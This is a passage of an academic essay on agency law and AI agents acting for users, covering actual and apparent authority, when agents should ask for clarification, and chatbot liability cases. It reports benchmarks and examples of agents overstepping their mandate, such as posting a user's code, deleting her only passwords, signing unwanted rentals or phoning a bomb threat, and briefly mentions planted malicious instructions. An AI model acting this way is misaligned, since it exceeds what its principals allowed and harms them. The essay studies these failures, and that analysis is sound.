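When a company overrides its user, the override is most often a refusal, and the result can still be the user's own act. Suppose that in case D the user herself asks for the charity discount, and the agent declines to claim that she runs a charity because its developer trained it not to deceive people. If she then agrees to pay the full price, the purchase is hers. The developer affected the outcome, but the agent made no false statement that could be attributed to the developer.

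Overriding can also mean narrowing the choice, as when a deployer allows its agent to buy only from twelve partner shops. If the agent finds 40 suitable chairs at one of them for £3,900, the order still falls within the user's instruction, and she is its author in Hobbes's sense. The deployer influenced the choice, as the owner of a shopping centre does by deciding which shops to let in, but influence alone does not give it a share in the contract. It may still owe her an explanation if it kept the restriction secret, particularly if she could have bought the same chairs elsewhere for £3,000.

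The answer changes when the deployer replaces the user's instruction with one of its own. Suppose the user writes "no rentals", but the deployer's standing instructions tell the agent to prefer rentals, and the agent signs the 12-month agreement in her name. Under Hobbes's rules, she is not the author of this contract, because she expressly excluded it. The deployer did not have her right to commit her money, so it could not authorize the rental on her behalf. The deployer is closer to the person in Hobbes who feigns authority and is then bound himself.

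If the user had accepted terms that clearly let the service choose between buying and renting, the company could argue that she had authorized it to choose. A vague clause she never noticed would be a poor basis for that argument, because she typed the opposite into the box provided for her instructions.

"Part-author" therefore seems the wrong description in most of these cases. A company can greatly influence a purchase without any of it being the company's act, and when the company replaces the user's instruction with its own, the result may not be the user's act at all. It makes more sense to divide an episode into separate acts. If the deployer had given the agent a standing instruction to claim charity status whenever a seller offered a discount for it, the lie would be the deployer's act, but the order for 40 chairs could still be the user's, depending on what her instruction allowed.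 Whether she also has to pay for harm caused by the lie is a separate question of liability.

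## How far a mandate reaches

The limits of the user's instruction about 40 chairs depend partly on what she wrote and partly on what any sensible buyer would take for granted. Lawyers call the authority that comes from a principal's own words and conduct *actual authority*. It is *express* when she has stated it, and *implied* when she hasn't but the agent can reasonably infer it.

### Express and implied authority

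Her instruction expressly authorizes the agent to order 40 chairs by Friday, within a price limit. It doesn't mention giving the seller her office address, paying for delivery or accepting a returns policy, but she can hardly get the chairs on time otherwise. Kolt notes that the Restatement extends an agent's authority to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, which covers all of these.

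Implied authority also covers choices between ways of doing the task. In Riedl and Desai's overnight-document example, which has a $100 limit, a private courier charges $95 and the postal service charges $75 but has recently been unreliable. An agent who picks the courier would probably be within his authority, even though it costs $20 more.

Under the American Law Institute's general test, an agent has actual authority for an act if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that she wants him to do it. A sincere but unreasonable belief is not enough, and neither is a wish the principal never showed. Authority also ends once circumstances have changed so much that the agent should realize she would no longer agree. If the office burns down on Wednesday and the agent knows it, an order for chairs on Thursday is outside the mandate, even if every figure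 still matches her instructions.

A test about belief is awkward to apply to software because, as Kolt points out, nobody has a reliable way to establish what an AI agent "knows". For most purposes, one can ask instead what a sensible person with the same instruction and information would have believed. This does not cover an agent that privately believes otherwise, but its log may help show that. If the agent's working notes include "the user will probably object to this", the owner has a good argument that the agent lacked authority, though a model's stated reasons are not always what produced its output.

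### The ticket to Japan

Shavit and colleagues don't explain how the agent in their cheesecake example came to buy a plane ticket to Japan, but its reasoning might have gone like this:

1. The user wants supplies for a Japanese cheesecake.
2. The best supplies are in Japanese shops.
3. To use those shops, she has to be in Japan.
4. A plane ticket would get her there.
5. She therefore wants the agent to buy a plane ticket.

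Step 2 is the obvious mistake, because a Japanese cheesecake is mostly eggs, cream cheese, flour and sugar, which any large supermarket sells. Better information would have prevented the purchase, but the reasoning would still have been flawed. Suppose the recipe did need a flour sold only over the counter at one shop in Osaka. Steps 2 to 4 would then be true and the ticket would be literally necessary, but it would still be absurd to think that she wanted it.

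The last step, from "this would help to achieve what she asked for" to "she wants this", is therefore the one that fails the test. People will spend only so much money and effort on most things, and many would not think a cake worth a flight to Asia. A human shopper who discovered the problem with the flour would conclude that he could not do the errand on terms she would accept, and would go back and tell her.

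Shavit and colleagues also describe an agent that gets this right. Its user asks for help baking a good chocolate cake that night, and it has the ingredients delivered with a printed recipe. The user didn't ask for the recipe, but it costs almost nothing, belongs to the same kind of errand, and can be thrown away. The ticket was expensive, had little to do with grocery shopping, and could no longer be refunded when the user noticed it. None of these features is decisive alone, since a user might well authorize an expensive, nonrefundable purchase, but together they make it very hard to believe that she authorized the ticket by asking for baking supplies.

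### Why no instruction is complete

The user could have added "and don't buy a plane ticket", but that would have excluded only one of the countless things she did not want. Economists who study *incomplete contracts* give three reasons why every real contract has gaps. The parties can't foresee everything that might happen. Even for what they can foresee, writing a clause often costs more than it is worth. And some terms, such as "use good judgement", are of little use in a dispute because a court can't easily check whether somebody kept to them. Much therefore depends on who gets to fill the gaps and by what standard.

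Kolt draws on a 2019 paper in which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this theory to AI. Riedl and Desai find the same problem in computer science, where a designer can't write down a goal that rules out every unwanted way of reaching it. Gaps can also be deliberate. Kolt cites the legal scholar Deborah DeMott, who observes that a principal may leave a decision open, expecting the agent to know more by the time it must be made. Burke made a similar case for letting members of parliament use their judgement.

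In an example from Desai and Riedl, a user tells an AI agent to plan and book two weeks in Bora Bora, with "some beach time but also some cool experiences". She has expressly authorized it to book, so it doesn't exceed its authority just by paying for a hotel. But she gave no budget or dates. A travel agent who had known her for ten years could probably book the trip from those instructions, but one who had never met her would be foolish to pay for anything before showing her a plan.

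Part of the difference is past dealings, which human agents use to fill gaps. If the chair buyer sent back a set of refurbished desks last year, her assistant knows not to order refurbished chairs. Human agents also use custom. Someone who buys for offices knows that business sellers often quote prices without tax. They also use common sense, which is enough to rule out 40 bar stools.

The text used to train an AI agent's language model describes a great deal of custom and common sense, probably more than any one purchasing assistant has picked up. But the agent knows about past dealings with a user only what its memory has stored. Custom can also be a poor guide when conditions change. Riedl and Desai suggest that someone who sends an agent for eggs implicitly wants them at the best price. After an outbreak of bird flu, the best price may be three times the usual one, and the agent has to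 choose between paying it and coming back without eggs.

In case B, the agent bought second-hand chairs for a user who never said "new". Her ceiling works out at £100 a chair, enough for a modest new chair or a good used one. Custom doesn't settle the matter, because many offices buy used furniture and many would never consider it, and this user has no history with the agent. She might be delighted to save money, or she might want new chairs because clients are visiting on Monday. A sensible assistant could believe either, so this case is doubtful, unlike the ticket to Japan.

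DeMott argues that an agent may not use gaps in an instruction to benefit himself or somebody else without the principal's consent. So if the second-hand dealer pays the agent's deployer a commission, the agent clearly cannot count that in favour of second-hand chairs when resolving the doubt.

### How well AI agents keep to the task

In 2026, several research groups measured how often AI agents go beyond what their users asked for. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) collects 44 documented cases of overreach and builds 286 tasks from them. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of acts outside the user's authorization. In one, the user asks the agent to find the cause of a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the fix but also posts some of her sensitive code on the forum from her account. The test environment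 deliberately leaves such acts possible, so the agent has to refrain from them on its own.

Zhang and colleagues ran four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, inside three different agent programs. The agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, settings and program to 26.6% for the worst. Among runs that completed the task, 19.1% included an unauthorized act, almost the same as the overall rate. Letting the models reason for longer made practically no difference.

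Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. That seems too strong, because they built every task around a known kind of failure and added some pressure towards it. Ordinary errands should go wrong less often. But they counted only the acts on each task's list, so an agent that overstepped in some other way was recorded as not overstepping.

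The comparisons between conditions are more informative than the overall rate. In 87 pairs of tasks, the agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs when someone had planted a malicious instruction, and in 23.5% when the pressure came from ordinary circumstances. Protecting an agent against people like the intruder in case E would therefore leave much of the problem in place. In another 91 pairs, the agents overstepped about as often when the unauthorized act would cause direct harm as when it would not. They apparently did not require much clearer permission for harmful acts than for harmless ones.

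Whether an agent exceeds its mandate can depend more on the software around the model than on the model itself. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four programming agents on 500 harmless requests, in about 7,500 runs. In a typical scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder quickly, and the folder contains some rubbish and the only copy of a set of passwords. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest, but three of the four products destroyed the passwords. Across all combinations of product and model, the rate of overreach ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% of runs inside OpenHands, a program that stops to ask before continuing, and in 27.7% inside Claude Code with the automatic permission gate disabled. These rates may be slightly too high. In a sample of 50 runs, human reviewers agreed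 with only about three quarters of the overreach verdicts, though all the errors came from one type of scenario.

Qu and colleagues also tested whether writing the limits down helps. In a pilot with 76 scenarios, one model overstepped in 17.1% of runs without a paragraph in the prompt on what the user consented to, and in none with it. In the main benchmark, which varied many other features at once, adding the paragraph made a difference of only 2.6 percentage points. Written limits seem to help, but the large effect in the pilot is probably not typical.

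*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) found a sharper contrast between written and unwritten rules. When a written policy settled the correct decision, the three models tested chose correctly between acting and asking in 97.3% to 100% of cases, and their few errors were unnecessary questions. Without such a policy, models were less consistent. Pochampally asked ten models whether to go ahead with a proposed action, then gave them the same situations as tasks to carry out with tools. Every model stopped to ask less often when carrying out the tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but asked the user in only 4.2% of the tasks. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but it would be unwise to trust an agent just because its model answers cautiously when asked about a proposed action.

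The right answer is also not always clear. Pochampally had three computer science students label the same situations, and they agreed only moderately. In 12 cases, the user had not asked for the action, such as moving a meeting when she had only wanted a list of conflicts. A majority of the students would still have taken the action in 8 of them. The models judged these cases much more strictly. Some users would therefore welcome some of the behaviour that a benchmark counts as overreach, and an agent can't find out which users without asking. *AM-Bench* (2026) suggests that agents are bad at this. When an instruction left out a constraint, they complied with the constraint less well and seldom asked about it.

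### A rule for doubtful cases

An agent that asked about everything would be useless. Kolt notes that the law sometimes requires an agent to seek clarification, but that every question takes up some of the time the principal hoped to save. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes that an agent ask only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve what it does next.

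Let *p* be the chance that the principal would reject the act, and *L* her loss if the agent does it anyway. Let *c* be the cost of asking her, *q* the chance that the opportunity disappears while the agent waits, and *V* what the opportunity is worth to her if she wants it. If the agent acts at once, its expected cost is *pL*. If it asks, she pays *c* for certain. She also loses *V* if she would have said yes, which has a chance of 1 − *p*, and the opportunity has gone, which has a chance of *q*. If she would have said no, the delay costs her nothing more. The agent should therefore ask when

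*pL* > *c* + *q*(1 − *p*)*V*.

In case B, suppose sending back or reselling used chairs she didn't want would cost her £500, and a question takes up attention she values at £5. There is a 20% chance that another buyer takes the chairs before she replies. If she wants them, they save her £900 compared with the new ones in case A. The first two rows of the table use these figures, and the other two change one of them.

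| Situation | *p* | *pL* | *c* + *q*(1 − *p*)*V* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is fairly likely to object | 0.3 | £150 | £131 | Ask |
| She is less likely to object | 0.2 | £100 | £149 | Act |
| As in the second row, but the seller will hold the chairs (*q* = 0) | 0.2 | £100 | £5 | Ask |
| As in the first row, but returns cost only £20 (*L* = £20) | 0.3 | £6 | £131 | Act |

With the original figures, the decision changes at a *p* of about 0.27, but no agent can estimate a stranger's taste in chairs that precisely. The other quantities are more useful to consider because the agent can sometimes change them. If the seller agrees to hold the chairs for an hour, the agent should ask unless it is about 99% sure of her answer. An agent in case B should therefore usually try to reserve the chairs before it calculates anything.

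Data on what people approve can give at least a rough idea of *p*. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond the assigned tasks. People who had to approve every action separately allowed, on average, 40% of these 7 when asked, but approval varied widely by action. In that group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. For that kind of user, *p* would be about 0.12 for the call and 0.79 for the post.

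Another group in Yan's study first wrote standing rules for categories such as spending money, and mostly chose "ask me". When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the extra actions. This may be partly because this group saw only the actions their rules had not already allowed or forbidden. Still, an approval rate doesn't measure a fixed preference, and nobody in the simulation risked real money.

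These results also complicate the finding by Zhang and colleagues that agents overstepped less often when they had asked first, in 14.0% of runs compared with 21.6%. The user in their tests was a program that refused every proposal outside the task, whereas real people often say yes. In Yan's study, a yes counts as letting overreach through, because the action was not part of the task. But under the Restatement's test, an agent that describes an act honestly and gets a yes has good reason to believe that the principal wants it, so the act is now within its authority. It is fair to worry that the principal did not think for long enough, but that concerns the quality of her decision rather than the agent's authority.

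The wording of the question also matters. In Pochampally's study, the agent acted on a plain yes in 97.5% of cases when it had simply asked permission, but in only 65% when it had offered an alternative. A direct request such as "May I buy these 40 second-hand chairs for £3,000?" is better than a paragraph about the used-furniture market.

The calculation can favor an act that the principal would probably reject. If returns are free and the possible gain is large, it favors going ahead even when *p* is 0.6. But an agent that expects a refusal does not reasonably believe that the principal wants the act, so it has no authority to do it. A low *p* is not enough for authority either, because the agent's belief has to come from something the principal said or did. The permit agent could have been quite sure that its user would be happy to avoid a parking fine, but she had only asked it to sort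 her email. The calculation can help an agent decide whether to rely on an uncertain reading of its mandate, but it cannot extend the mandate.

The rule also requires an agent to account for its uncertainty, because one that always sets *p* near zero will never ask. Kolt mentions proposals to train AI agents to be "humble" about their principal's goals, which would make them more likely to seek clarification.

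### Why the ceiling is not part of the calculation

Suppose the agent finds 40 excellent chairs for £4,300 that normally cost £6,000, and the offer ends within the hour. The agent estimates a 10% chance that the user would object, and a £300 loss to her if she does. It values the bargain at £1,700 and thinks there is an even chance of losing it by waiting. The expected cost is £30 for acting and £770 for asking. By the formula, the agent should buy the chairs despite the £4,000 ceiling.

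The agent should not pay £4,300, because the user has already given the answer that *p* is supposed to estimate. The rule is for cases in which her words leave the agent in doubt, and "at most £4,000" clearly excludes £4,300. Under the Restatement, an agent has a duty to act only within the scope of his actual authority, with no exception for bargains. Hobbes likewise holds that the author is bound only as far as the commission goes.

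In practice, the limit also spares the user from having to explain her reasons for it. She may have a grant that pays for nothing above £4,000, or rent due on Friday from the same account. If the agent treats the limit as one consideration among others, she has to check what it does and loses much of the benefit of delegating. Sellers would also learn to exploit such an agent. A banner that reads "Today only, normally £6,000" raises both *q* and *V*, and it costs the seller nothing to display.

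The agent can still ask whether she wants to go above £4,000 this once. If she doesn't reply within the hour, it has to let the offer go. She will sometimes lose a good set of chairs this way, and may be annoyed. That seems an acceptable tradeoff for a limit that holds, especially since Pochampally's results suggest that models follow explicit rules far more reliably than they judge unclear ones.

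Interpreting a limit is different from overriding it. If the user hasn't said whether her £4,000 limit includes tax, the agent can reasonably work that out or ask. Kolt notes that a sensible interpretation can occasionally depart from the literal instruction. If she wrote "Friday the 12th" and the 12th is a Thursday, an agent that has the chairs delivered on Thursday has probably done what she wanted, whichever day she meant. The agent has no similar argument for spending £4,300 when the limit is £4,000.

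### Acts that must be one's own

Some acts lie outside every mandate, however clearly the principal words it. Under the American Law Institute's rule, if the law does not allow a principal to delegate an act, an agent's performance of it does not count as the principal's own.

Making a will is an example of an act that an agent can't complete alone. A lawyer or an AI agent can draft the document, which may be most of the work, but it becomes a will only when the person signs it with the formalities the law requires. In England, someone else may sign for her if she is present and directs them to. If an AI agent signed it online while she slept, the document would still be only a draft.

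Voters in public elections must usually cast their own votes too, though Britain, for example, lets a voter appoint another registered voter as a proxy. Shareholders can normally send a proxy to a company meeting, and the Restatement has rules for that. The difference is probably that a shareholder's vote protects an investment, which she may leave a professional to manage, whereas a public election is supposed to record what the citizens themselves decided.

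So better AI would not change the rule. Even if a model could predict a woman's vote perfectly from her messages, the vote would not be hers until she cast it. With the chairs, however, a perfect prediction of her wishes would remove most of the reasons to ask her.

A mandate is also limited by the principal's legal capacity and by the form in which she gives it. Under the Restatement, she can act through an agent only if she would have the legal capacity to do the act in person at that time. Hobbes held a similar principle, that nobody can authorize what he has no right to do. Where the law requires her to sign a document giving the agent authority, as it often does for sales of land, she is generally not bound unless she has signed one. Someone who tells a voice assistant to sell her house may therefore not have authorized the sale in the form the law requires, even if she meant it.

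### Unlawful instructions

Under the Restatement, an agent's duty to follow the principal's instructions covers only lawful ones. Even when the principal asks for something lawful, the agent may choose unlawful means. Desai and Riedl discuss an example by the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, in which a student asks an AI agent to help her cope with a boring class, and it phones in a bomb threat. The threat would end the class, but as with the ticket to Japan, it is a mistake to assume that the student wants whatever achieves her goal. An agent should assume that its principal wants lawful means unless she has given it reason to think otherwise, and in that case it should refuse.

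In the second case, the principal orders the wrongful act itself. For example, an employer tells his bookkeeper to forge the accounts, and the bookkeeper does it. Hobbes's sixth rule, from *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, makes the wrong the employer's alone if the bookkeeper had covenanted to obey him. Modern law generally holds both liable, the employer because he ordered the forgery and the bookkeeper because following an order is no defense.

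Hobbes's excuse applies only to an agent who has promised to obey. Modern law does not recognize a promise to obey unlawful orders, so the bookkeeper breaks no duty by refusing and does not meet Hobbes's condition. The two positions are therefore closer in structure than they look, and they disagree about how much a promise of obedience can include. Hobbes needed it to include a great deal because he wanted subjects to obey a sovereign whose orders they thought wrong, but an employer has no comparable claim to obedience.

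Holding the human agent liable gives the victim a second person to claim from. It also gives the bookkeeper a strong reason to refuse to help with fraud, which protects people he will never meet. A dishonest employer has to find someone willing to risk prison, and sometimes nobody is.

The employer who ordered the forgery is still liable when an AI agent carries it out, and he can't reduce his share by blaming the software. If anything, his position is worse than with a human bookkeeper, because nobody else chose to go along with it. The victim can no longer sue the bookkeeper as well, but the bookkeeper may not have had much money, and the victim might have a claim against the deployer or developer instead.

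The bookkeeper's fear of prison is harder to replace. Placing legal duties on the AI agent would not do so, because the agent has nothing to fear from breaking them. Its refusal has to come from training or controls in the surrounding software. Riedl and Desai expect that models with the usual safety training will often refuse malicious requests, but they point out that a determined user can run a model that never had such training. An employer with the right computer and some technical skill would no longer need to persuade a person to break the law.

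## What third parties may believe and whether they must deal with an agent

The company that rents out the furniture in case C never sees the user's instruction or the limits she set, because she gave them only to her AI agent. It sees a name, an office address, a card number and a ticked box next to its terms, and from these it has to judge whether she will pay rent for the next 12 months.

### Apparent authority in three steps

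A third party in this position can sometimes rely on *apparent authority*, which binds a principal to an act she never authorized. Apparent authority depends on what the third party could reasonably believe, whereas actual authority depends on what the agent could reasonably believe. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains that either belief must trace back to something the principal said or did.

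Suppose a restaurant owner introduces Marta to a wine merchant as "our new buyer". He has privately told her not to spend more than £500 at a time, but she orders £800 of wine. A court would look at three things:

1. What the owner said or did. He called Marta the buyer in front of the merchant.
2. What the merchant believed as a result. He thought she could order wine for the restaurant.
3. Whether that belief was reasonable. It was, because £800 is an ordinary wine order for a restaurant. It would not have been if she had ordered a van.

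The restaurant therefore owes the £800, even though Marta broke her instructions. A model instruction for American juries, the Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, also requires the third party to have relied on the principal's conduct to its own detriment, for instance by delivering the wine. The principal may have created the belief unintentionally, but the agent's acts alone are never enough, so it would not have been enough for Marta to walk into the shop and say that she bought for the restaurant.

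A related rule, *estoppel*, covers principals who did less. According to Open Casebook's *Estoppel*, it can bind someone who carelessly caused the false belief, or who knew about it and took no reasonable steps to correct it. For example, an owner who hears that Marta is calling herself his buyer should probably tell the wine merchants that she has no authority to buy for him.

Courts sometimes reject a third party's claim that it reasonably believed someone had authority to act for another person. In *Justin Gayles et al. v. Sky Zone*, a New Jersey case, a child broke a leg at a trampoline park after someone other than the parent had signed the park's waiver. The park argued that it had reasonably believed this person could sign for the parent. On the evidence it had at that stage, the court refused to enforce the waiver.

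Software is not an agent in the Restatement's sense, but it may not need to be for apparent authority to apply. The American Law Institute defines apparent authority as a power held by "an agent or other actor", so the actor need not have agreed to anything or owe the principal any duties. It is less clear whether a program can be an "actor". Still, the doctrine mainly concerns the dealings between the principal and the third party, which a court can examine without deciding how to classify the software.

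### The risk Hobbes put on strangers

Under Hobbes's third rule, a stranger deals with an actor at his own risk. The wine merchant would bear the risk of every private limit on Marta's spending, and could protect himself only by asking to see her commission. Apparent authority shifts the risk of private limits to the owner, but the merchant still bears the risk of believing claims that the owner did nothing to support.

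The modern division is better for everyday trade because the owner can tell the merchant about the £500 limit in one phone call, whereas the merchant would have to phone an owner about every order. Hobbes came close to this view when he protected outsiders who lend to a company of merchants. His stricter rule suits rare and important dealings, such as a treaty or the sale of an estate, where asking for papers takes little effort compared with what is at stake.

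### Can the rental company hold her to 12 months?

Suppose the agent signs a one-year agreement to rent chairs at £300 a month, or £3,600 in total. It has no actual authority to sign, because the user asked it to order chairs, not rent them. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) warns that agents can easily overstep in this way, by filling gaps in their instructions and leaving users with obligations they never intended. To hold the user to the agreement, the rental company has to point to something she said or did.

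A seller looking for evidence of an agent's authority will probably start with the user's name and card. As FBT Gibbons' *The Authority Problem* points out, an authenticated transaction is not necessarily an authorized one. But the user, unlike someone whose card was stolen, deliberately gave the agent her details to deal with strangers for her. A seller can rely on that conduct for an ordinary purchase, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent may commit her for a year. Similarly, an office junior with the company card can buy paper, but few suppliers would let him sign a lease.

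The agent's own assurance that it may sign adds nothing. Advertising by the service, such as "handles all your office needs", is not the user's statement either. The company could argue that she adopted the advertising by choosing the service, but this argument seems weak if she never drew the company's attention to the advertising. People can often judge a human employee's authority from a job title, because they know roughly what an office manager, for example, may sign. AI agents have no settled equivalent of a job title.

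The company should therefore probably lose if it knew it was dealing with an AI agent and had no other grounds for believing the agent was authorized. Its case is stronger if the agent presented itself as the user, because the company would have had no reason to ask about anyone's authority and the user would have supplied the means of misleading it. So a user has a selfish reason to prefer an agent that identifies itself as an AI.

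Past dealings could reverse the result. If the same agent rented desks from the company last spring and the user paid every month without complaint, the company could infer from her payments that she lets it rent furniture. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that a user who repeatedly allows an AI agent to do a category of tasks may even give it implied actual authority for them.

A published spending limit can help either the user or the company. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* discusses protocols that let an agent show sellers the limits of its authority to buy. If the user's published limit is "purchases only, up to £4,000", the company can't reasonably believe that the agent may sign a rental, and not having looked at the limit should not excuse it. But if the limit says only "up to £4,000", it helps the company, because the year's rent of £3,600 is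 within it. The user would have done better to publish the kinds of commitment she allows as well as the amount. If the rent were £400 a month, the year's total would be £4,800, and the company would have to explain why it compared only the first payment with her limit.

Suppose instead that AI agents are known to overcommit. General benchmarks of overreach are weak evidence about furniture rentals, and a company's own records would be better. If users dispute every third rental that an agent signs, the company has good reason to doubt that the next one is authorized, and it could resolve that doubt with a short email asking the user to confirm. If it skips the email because it profits from rentals that users don't notice, its belief that the agent had authority is hardly reasonable.

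The company might answer that she also knew agents overcommit and was careless to use the agent. But estoppel protects people whom the principal's carelessness has misled, and a company that already knows about the overcommitting is not misled in the same way. UNCITRAL's article on unexpected actions could lead to a similar result.

Even if the rental binds her, some of its clauses may not. Cripps' *Artificial acceptance* (2026) notes that a seller must bring its terms sufficiently to a buyer's attention before the contract is made. If an automatic renewal is hidden in paragraph 31, the agent may have read it in a second, but the rule is meant to give the buyer a chance to object. A company that knows the agent tends to overcommit should not assume that she had that chance.

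### When a company's own chatbot gets it wrong

In the best-known chatbot dispute, the company was the principal and the customer was the third party. Jake Moffatt needed a flight to his grandmother's funeral and asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused his refund request.

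A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled for Moffatt in February 2024. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument, as McMillan's *A Word of Caution* reports, and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. Air Canada pointed out that the correct policy was on another page, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know which part of the site to trust.

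The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation (Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*), although the case is often cited as if the chatbot had made a binding promise. It found that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). It awarded $650.88 in damages. A claim based on apparent authority would have required Moffatt to show that he reasonably believed the chatbot could set the terms of a fare, but not that the airline had been careless.

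It can be hard to show that a third party reasonably believed an agent had authority. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a small British business whose chatbot gave a customer an 80% discount code. The customer placed a large order and paid a deposit, but the owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. By putting the chatbot on its official service channel, the business suggested that customers could rely on it. But most people would ask a human shop assistant to check before believing an offer of 80% off a large order, and there is no obvious reason to trust a chatbot more.

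The Hangzhou Internet Court reached the opposite result from *Moffatt* in December 2025. A general-purpose chatbot gave a Mr Liang wrong information about a university campus, insisted that it was right, and said he would receive 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It also suggested that he sue in that court, which he did, seeking 9,999 yuan. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), the court held that the chatbot was not the provider's agent, representative or messenger, and that Liang could not reasonably rely on its promise. The court also found that the provider had taken reasonable care, partly because it had displayed prominent warnings about accuracy.

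The two results are compatible if each is judged by what the company had led people to expect. Air Canada offered its chatbot as a source of information about the airline. The Chinese provider offered conversation on any subject and had given no sign that the program could promise payment on its behalf. But the Hangzhou court also relied on the uncertain, probabilistic nature of AI output. That reason is too broad, because it would let an airline disown its chatbot's advice about its own fares by switching to a chatbot that generates answers probabilistically.

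More rulings are coming. CMS (2026) lists a German case about a medical practice whose chatbot wrongly described its two doctors as specialists in aesthetic surgery. As of June 2026, the case could be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. But all these disputes concern a company's own chatbot, which it had offered to the public, so they don't establish what the rental company in case C may assume about a program running an errand for someone else.

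### The ten-bitcoin trades

When software acts on both sides, there may be no human belief to examine when the deal is made. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide how to treat a deal that no reasonable person would have accepted.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own software. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges, and orders on its exchange thinned out. Quoine's system then wrongly flagged two customers who had traded with borrowed ether as people who might not be able to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The only offers left were at B2C2's fallback price of about 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 received some 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.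 Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 knew it. The majority of the court held that the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. It also held that B2C2 lacked the necessary knowledge. Because both sides had used *deterministic* software, which always gives the same output for the same input, the majority considered what B2C2's programmer knew from the time of programming until the trade. It asked whether he had set the price knowing, or with reason to know, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, and had meant to profit from that. He had mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect it in unusual conditions. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

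Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. That was easy to answer, because B2C2's programmer had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote. His test is more convincing when the price is 250 times the market rate. The majority's test lets traders know in advance which deals will stand, but it protects B2C2's windfall.

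Neither test helps the user much in case C. The programmer of a rental website has no reason to think that customers rent chairs only by mistake, and a reasonable trader would find £300 a month normal. The majority's test would help her more if the company had designed its page so that agents mistook the monthly rent for a purchase price. Applying the test to the AI agent's side would be harder, because the same instruction may produce a purchase one day and a rental the next, and nobody programmed either outcome.

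Mance also raised the question of authority in passing, though the parties had not argued it. Quoine's system had sold bitcoin that one of the customers did not have, and he doubted that the system could have had "ostensible authority", another name for apparent authority, to bind that customer to such a sale. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* suggests agency law, including ostensible authority, as one way to attribute the acts of AI that is more autonomous than a mere tool. For a rental at a normal price, agency law is more useful than the law of mistake.

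### May a shop turn the agent away?

A seller who bears the risk of unauthorized deals has a strong reason to refuse AI agents altogether. Under Hobbes's rule, refusal would often be the only sensible policy. Apparent authority weakens this reason but doesn't remove it, since the seller may still have to argue about whether it was reasonable to believe the agent had authority.

For now, American websites have considerable freedom to refuse. The Ninth Circuit made hacking law a less useful weapon when it held, in Cooley's summary, that the user and not Perplexity had accessed Amazon. But a website can still ban agents in its terms of service, try to block them, and close the accounts of users who send them. Pattison and colleagues want to limit this freedom with three principles:

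- *Delegation.* If a user is entitled to use a service, she should normally be able to do so through an authenticated agent, which must keep to whatever limits apply to her.
- *Transparency.* Platforms should disclose which agents they admit or block and why. Agents should identify themselves and whoever authorized them. Where a human could visit anonymously, the agent need only show that somebody has authorized it.
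- *Proportional restriction.* A platform may restrict agents only to deal with a concrete risk. The restriction has to suit that aim, no milder measure may achieve it, and its costs must not exceed its benefits.

One objection to delegation is that a gym can stop a member from lending her card to a friend. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend gets a benefit he would otherwise have to pay for, whereas an AI agent would never have been a customer. The company behind the agent might have been one, however, since it may want the data. They therefore treat an agent that also collects training data for its developer as exceeding its authority.

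The second and third principles depend on each other. An agent that identifies itself is easier to block, and Ropes & Gray notes that Perplexity declined to use an identifier that would have let Amazon block its agent. Few developers will voluntarily identify their agents unless platforms must give good reasons for blocking them, and platforms can hardly distinguish among agents that hide what they are.

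### The platforms' objections

Platforms complain first about load. Some told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single query can generate 20 times the traffic of a human user. Pattison and colleagues reply that most AI traffic comes from programs that collect training data, which their principles would not protect. By one estimate, these programs produced up to 32 times as much traffic as user-directed agents in 2025. This reply addresses total traffic but not the load from a single query, for which they would allow restrictions based on cost. A fee or a speed limit is milder than a ban.

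Under the third principle, fraud, privacy and safety are all legitimate grounds for restrictions. The dispute is about how broad the restrictions may be. Pattison and colleagues would let a shop stop agents from buying controlled substances, for example, but not exclude every agent because some might try. They also accept that some places, such as support groups, may be for humans only.

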